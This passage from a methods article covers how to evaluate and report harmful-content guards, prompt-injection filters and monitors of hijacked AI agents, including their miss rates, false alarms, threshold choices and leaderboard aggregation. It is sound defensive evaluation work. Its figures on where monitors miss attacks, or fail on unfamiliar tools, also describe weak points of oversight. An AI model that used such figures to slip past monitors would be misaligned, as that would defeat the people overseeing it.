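Labels in matched sets also need checking, because the two halves often differ in a single detail. In a small check for the audit, a person who hadn't seen the labels saw danger in only 4 of 20 MSSBench situations labeled unsafe in the "offensive" category. This suggests that the category mixes offensiveness with danger, but one person and 20 items are too few to estimate an error rate. Without the category, the part of the gap that no threshold can fix changed by at most 0.3 points for either model. The within-pair part is more fragile, since reversing the labels of 9 to 11 carefully chosen pairs,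 under 2% of the total, would make its interval include zero.

### Hard and ordinary benign items

Matched pairs make a detector look worse than it would on ordinary traffic, because most harmless requests don't resemble attacks. In one of the Russian sets from Oblakov and colleagues, the guard flagged 24 (5.3%) of the 450 benign requests written to match harmful ones, and 45 (1.2%) of the 3,784 other benign requests, which were in their original wording. If 1% of requests were harmful, the guard's estimated precision would be 0.15 using the first rate and 0.45 using the second.

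Both rates are valid. The first matters for a service for pharmacists, while a general chatbot's rate will probably be closer to the second. Combining them gives 1.6%, which reflects the set's mix of the two kinds of negatives. Evaluators should therefore score hard negatives and a random sample of benign traffic separately.

Oblakov and colleagues also tested the guard on a set of even harder harmless material, which they held back until the guard was finished. The set includes 71 safe replies to attempted attacks, many written in character for a role-play. The guard flagged 40 of these replies (56%), compared with 4.3% of the benign replies in a set used during development.

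Agent monitors need a third score for failed attacks. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck flags 21.2% of failed attacks when it runs on Llama and 6.3% when it runs on Claude. These alerts count as false alarms only if the team doesn't want to hear about failed attempts.

### Labeling a sample of logs

A company that runs a guard can get both classes from its own logs, which avoids mixing sources. Harmful messages are rare in those logs, so labeling a random sample spends most of the effort on harmless ones. It is more efficient to label every message the guard flagged and a random sample of those it passed, then weight each labeled message by one divided by its probability of selection.

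Suppose a log has 100,000 messages and the guard flagged 1,000. Reviewers label all 1,000 flagged messages and a random 2,000 of the other 99,000. Each unflagged message had a 2,000/99,000 chance of selection, so each one labeled represents 49.5 unflagged messages.

| Group | Messages | Labeled | Harmful found | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
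| Passed | 99,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 49.5 | 396 |

The log therefore contains about 996 harmful messages, and the guard caught 600 of them, a recall of 60%. Its false-positive rate is 400 out of about 99,004 benign messages, or 0.4%. Without the weights, the evaluator would greatly overstate both rates, with a recall of 600/608, or 99%, and a false-positive rate of 400/2,392, or 17%.

Precision is exactly 60% for this log because reviewers labeled every flagged message. Recall is much less certain because it depends on the 8 harmful messages found among those that passed. The 95% interval for that count puts recall between about 43% and 78%. Labeling 3,000 random messages from the whole log would give a similar range for recall, so labeling every flagged message mainly improves the estimates of precision and the false-positive rate.

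To estimate recall better, reviewers can label a larger share of the passed messages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 4,000 highest-scoring passed messages contain 320 of the 396 misses. Labeling 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the remaining 95,000 reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses to 90, from about 138 when all 2,000 are chosen at random. Reviewers still need to sample the low-scoring group, because otherwise they would never find the attacks to which the guard gives low scores.

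Large weights also magnify labeling mistakes. If reviewers mislabeled 4 benign messages as harmful in the original sample of 2,000, these errors would add 198 misses that never happened, and estimated recall would fall from 60% to 50%. A second reviewer should check every message in that sample that the first reviewer labeled harmful, which is only about a dozen here.

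## How should results on such sets be reported?

Readers can interpret a score on near-constant labels only if they also know how many items each class has and how many errors the detector made on each. An evaluator can supply this information in seven steps:

1. Count the harmful and benign items that received a usable verdict, and the items that didn't.
2. Use the counts to decide whether a class is absent, too small, or just a small share of a large set.
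3. Name the positive class, the outputs that count as flags, and the rule for choosing the threshold.
4. Publish the confusion matrix, with the scores for always flagging and never flagging.
5. Report recall and the false-positive rate, where defined, with 95% intervals.
6. Mark the other measures as undefined. Readers would take a 0 for a failure and a 1 for a perfect result.
7. Give precision only at a stated base rate, and describe the benign items behind it.

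Oblakov and colleagues do much of this for the Russian set they held back until their guard was finished. It has 156 requests, all attacks, and 156 replies, 85 harmful and 71 safe. They print "n/a" for the false-positive rate and macro-F1 on the requests, and give Wilson intervals for the error rates they can measure. Combining the requests and replies gives a macro-F1 of 0.655, but they don't use it as a summary because the requests, which are half of the combined set, have only one class.

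### What counts as a flag

Some detectors have more than two outputs, so the evaluator has to decide which count as flags. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own filter, CASCADE, which checks text before it reaches software that connects a language model to outside tools. CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person.

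In one configuration, CASCADE's false-positive rate is 11.70% if referrals count as flags and 1.51% if only blocks do. An operator could not learn from either figure that the filter referred 68.5% of all texts to a person. Adding a language model as a reviewer turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, but the confusion matrix stayed the same because both outputs counted as flags. An evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing the number of items that received each output before grouping the outputs into two classes.

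It also matters whether a false-positive rate is counted per rule or per action. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tests models that check a coding agent's actions against 23 rules that each block an action when triggered. The paper reports both the error rate for each rule and the share of harmless actions that trigger at least one rule. If each rule wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others, the 23 rules together would block 21% of them.

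Evaluators should also report the false-positive rate that a threshold actually produces, which can differ from the target. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports a recall of 0.49 for Llama Guard 4 on prompt injections at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. When thresholds were instead chosen on 500 random calibration splits, recall was 0.52, but the false-positive rate was 11%.

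### Items without a usable verdict

Guards that generate text sometimes refuse to answer or produce output that the evaluation code can't read. Dropping these items can distort the results even if they are a small share of the test set, because they can be a large share of the rarer class.

Suppose detector B flags 2 of the 20 benign prompts in the mostly harmful set, passes 8 and gives no readable verdict on the other 10. Those 10 are only 1% of the set's 1,000 prompts, but dropping them removes half of the benign class and makes the false-positive rate 2/10, or 20%. If the deployed system would let a prompt through when the detector gives no readable verdict, the rate is 2/20, or 10%. If it would block the prompt, the rate is 12/20, or 60%.

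Oblakov and colleagues score each guard only on the items for which it gives a usable verdict. Of their 1,540 combinations of guard and dataset, 81 are missing some items, with 24.6% missing in the worst case. On the set of 945 replies, Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard was scored on only 913. The full set has 61 harmful replies, so the guard's recall would be based on only 29 if the 32 missing replies were all harmful, but the loss would hardly matter if they were all benign.

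Other evaluators keep the missing verdicts in the calculation. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* counts an error from the model's provider as a miss when the action is hazardous. For InjecAgent, a test of whether agents follow planted instructions, Wang and colleagues calculate two limits, one treating every invalid output as safe and the other treating every one as a successful attack. Calculating both is a good approach when nobody knows how a deployed system would handle the failure, and Wang and colleagues needed it because one model gave valid outputs on only 38.7% of the items.

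Abbasi and colleagues follow the released rule of AlignmentCheck, a monitor of agent actions, which flags a step if the monitor's output is unreadable. The Claude version refused to answer 174 times on AgentDojo. Excluding these refusals lowers its false-positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, or by about four sessions out of 392. If recall stayed the same, this would raise its precision at a 2% attack rate from 0.32 to 0.39.

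### A model report for detector B

The following example reports B's results on the original, mostly harmful set. B gave a usable verdict for every prompt, and we assume the benign prompts are ordinary requests.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts collected / scored / without a usable verdict | 1,000 / 1,000 / 0 |
| Prompts in each class | 980 harmful, 20 benign |
| Kind of benign prompt | Ordinary requests, no hard negatives |
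| Positive class | Harmful |
| Decision rule | B's own yes-or-no verdict, fixed before the test |
| Confusion matrix | TP 882, FN 98, FP 2, TN 18 |
| Recall | 90% (95% interval 88% to 92%) |
| False-positive rate | 10% (95% interval 1% to 32%) |
| F1 | 0.946 (always flagging: 0.990, never flagging: 0) |
| Accuracy | 0.900 (always flagging: 0.980, never flagging: 0.020) |
| AUROC over a range of thresholds | Not available, because B gives no scores |
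| Precision if 1% of prompts are harmful | 0.083 (0.03 to 0.42, from uncertainty in the false-positive rate) |

If this report gave only "F1 = 0.946", a reader would probably take that for a strong result, without knowing that flagging every prompt gets 0.990. The reader would also learn almost nothing about false alarms, because on this set a detector gets an F1 of 0.946 whether it catches 880 harmful prompts and flags no benign ones or catches 897 and flags all 20 benign prompts.

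The full report supports the claim that B catches about nine in ten harmful prompts like these, but not that it is suitable for ordinary users.

If the set had no benign prompts, the evaluator would report the false-positive rate and precision at 1% as "undefined" and could leave out F1, because it would depend only on recall.

### Seven recommendations for agent monitors

Abbasi and colleagues end their study of hijacked agents with seven recommendations for evaluating detectors that read records of agent sessions. Four of the recommendations relate to the base rate.

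| | Recommendation | Connection to the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report AUROC with calibrated average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, at stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%, with intervals from the full test set. | Direct |
| 2 | Describe the benign sessions behind every precision figure, and give the false-positive rate for each kind of benign session and recall for each attack pattern. | Covers the mix within the benign class |
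| 3 | Report what share of the tool calls in the test use tools that the detector saw in training, and include a test with many new tools. | None |
| 4 | Fix thresholds without using test data, and report how they perform on each test set. If tools may be new, hide some tool names during training. | None |
| 5 | Include a simple baseline that uses the text of the records, and test any cue that an attacker could change. | None |
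| 6 | When testing on a second benchmark, also train a detector within that benchmark for comparison, and state how failed attacks are labeled. | The labeling of failed attacks changes the base rate |
| 7 | Test released monitors in the same way, including their own decision rule at a stated attack rate. | Direct |

The third and fourth recommendations still matter for precision, because new tools can change the false-positive rate. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names at test time, the combined model's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the sequence model's rose from 4.5% to 74%. An evaluator who put the original rates into the precision formula would badly underestimate the false alarms at a company whose agents use unfamiliar tools.

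The recommendations assume that a test set has enough items of both classes. They don't cover single-class sets or the reporting of a constant detector's scores, so an evaluator with near-constant labels also needs the first six steps of the procedure above.

### Averages over several datasets

Leaderboards usually combine many datasets into one score, and a reader of the combined score can't see which datasets lack a class. HiveTrace, whose researchers built HiveTraceGuard-Pro, publishes the rules for its leaderboard of guards. For a dataset with both classes, the score is the harmonic mean of specificity and recall:

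dataset score = 2 × specificity × recall / (specificity + recall)

A dataset with only harmful items contributes recall and the miss rate, and one with only benign items contributes specificity and the false-positive rate. The leaderboard takes the harmonic mean of the dataset scores in each group, then the geometric mean of the group scores. A low score lowers both kinds of mean more than it lowers a plain average.

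The harmonic mean of specificity and recall is a better choice than F1 because it doesn't depend on the base rate, and a constant detector gets 0. On the English part of XSafety, one of the benchmarks that Oblakov and colleagues use, one guard has a false-positive rate of 1.000 and an F1 of 0.960, but its harmonic mean is practically 0. An F1 that high at that false-positive rate is possible only if at least 92% of the scored items are harmful. Among the 31 guards that flagged fewer than 95% of the benign items, the best F1 is 0.675.

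However, the protection against over-flagging works only where a dataset has benign items, and seven of the 19 groups behind Oblakov and colleagues' overall ranking score, the "aggregate key", have none. Suppose a developer adjusts a guard so that it flags more, and its error rates are the same in every group:

| Setting | Recall | FPR | Each of 7 attack-only groups | Each of 12 mixed groups | Aggregate of 19 |
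|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 5% | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.843 |
| Flags more | 95% | 30% | 0.950 | 0.806 | 0.856 |

The guard now blocks six times as many harmless requests, and its score falls in every group where false alarms affect the score. The aggregate still rises because the seven attack-only groups score higher with the extra recall and contain no harmless requests to block.

The published group scores are enough to recalculate the key for the leading guards. The next table leaves out the seven attack-only groups: SimpleSafetyTests, S-Eval, Aya Red-teaming, CSRT, MultiJail, StrongREJECT++ and the prompt injections. The last column also leaves out RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of toxic text.

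| Guard | All 19 groups | 12 groups with benign items | 11 groups, without RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 0.764 | 0.692 | 0.792 |
| SingGuard-2B | 0.755 | 0.723 | 0.757 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.743 | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.742 | 0.673 | 0.755 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 0.738 | 0.723 | 0.763 |

YuFeng-XGuard falls from first to fourth among these five when the attack-only groups are removed, and returns to first when RTP-LX is also removed. Its rank depends heavily on RTP-LX, where it scores 0.157, so over-flagging alone does not explain its lead.

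One of the four datasets in RTP-LX has near-constant labels, with only 26 benign replies out of 999. A guard that caught 95% of the harmful replies and flagged 24 of the benign ones would score 0.14 on it. If the guard flagged 23 benign replies instead, it would score 0.21. A single reply can therefore change the dataset's score substantially, and that score counts as much within RTP-LX as each of the other three.

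Neither the leaderboard nor the paper gives intervals for its rankings. HiveTrace warns that small differences may not be statistically significant, and Oblakov and colleagues tell readers not to treat the order of two guards as stable when their scores are as close as those in third and fourth place (0.7432 and 0.7420).

A simple improvement is to average the false-positive rate and the miss rate separately, each over the groups where it can be measured. Oblakov and colleagues also do this. Their guard's false-positive rate averages 25.4% over the 12 groups with benign items, and its miss rate averages 18.4% over all 19 groups. Making the guard flag more items would raise the false-positive rate and lower the miss rate.

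### Is one headline number enough?

A developer choosing a guard often can't tell from two error rates which is better, because one guard may miss less while another raises fewer false alarms. A single number ranks all the candidates, and a team can use it to select a model automatically during training.

*BENCHMARKING OPEN-SOURCE SAFETY GUARD MODELS*, which compares 14 guards on 79,331 samples, argues that recall is the critical measure because missed harm is a greater risk than false alarms. Missed harm may well be the greater risk, but a ranking by recall alone does not count false alarms at all.

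Raucle's leaderboard of prompt-attack detectors reports F1 as a single-number summary, with the false-positive rate next to it. It also lists "always allow" and "always block", so readers can see what scores a detector has to beat. Doing this takes almost no work and would improve other leaderboards too.

The best way to get a single number is to state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends expected cost, which adds up the errors weighted by their costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, the formula for a detector is:

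expected cost = π × (cost of a miss) × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) × FPR

π is the base rate expected in use, and only the two error rates come from the test set. Ferrer then divides the result by the cost of always flagging or never flagging, whichever is lower, so a detector that scores above 1 is worse than that constant answer. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) also recommends expected cost, and advises against both F1 and the Matthews correlation. One of Ferrer's objections to F1 is that when two detectors make the same number of errors on a test set, F1 is higher for the one that flags more items, whether or not the flags are correct.

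The detectors of hijacked agents from Abbasi and colleagues show how this works. Suppose attackers hijack 20 of every 1,000 sessions, and a false alarm costs one unit, the time an analyst spends on a harmless session. The sequence model misses 6.4 hijacks and raises 44 false alarms per 1,000 sessions. AlignmentCheck with Llama misses 3.1 and raises 217. Their total costs depend on the cost of a miss:

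| Choice | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | **108** | 680 | 6,404 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 247 | **523** | 3,277 |
| Flag nothing | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Flag everything | 980 | 980 | **980** |

If a miss costs 10 units, the sequence model is the best choice, and AlignmentCheck is worse than having no detector. If a miss costs 100, AlignmentCheck is best. If it costs 1,000, the team should investigate every session, or at least lower both detectors' thresholds. Ferrer points out that a detector with a well-chosen threshold never costs more than a constant answer.

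AlignmentCheck's errors do less total harm than the sequence model's when a miss is more than about 52 times as harmful as a false alarm, so the team only has to decide whether the ratio is above or below 52. If one detector had lower rates of both kinds of error, its errors would do less total harm at any ratio.

A summary metric implies a relative weight for misses and false alarms even when the report doesn't state one. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* summarizes its results with Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. Ranking detectors by J is equivalent to ranking them by expected loss when a miss is (1 − π) / π times as bad as a false alarm, where π is the attack rate. At a 2% attack rate, that ratio is 49, just below the break-even ratio of 52, so the sequence model scores slightly higher on J, at 0.637 against 0.626. A team that thinks a miss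 is 100 times as bad as a false alarm would choose the wrong detector if it ranked by J.

The main objection to expected cost is that people disagree about the costs, especially for rare and serious harm. A benchmark's designers can't settle that disagreement, but if they publish both error rates, each user can apply their own costs.

However, stating the costs of errors doesn't make up for having too few benign prompts. If 1% of prompts are harmful and a miss counts as much as 10 false alarms, detector B has an expected cost of 109 per 1,000 prompts, compared with 100 for flagging nothing. But B's false-positive rate was estimated from only 20 benign prompts, so its expected cost could be anywhere from about 22 to 324, and the mostly harmful set can't show whether B is better than no detector.
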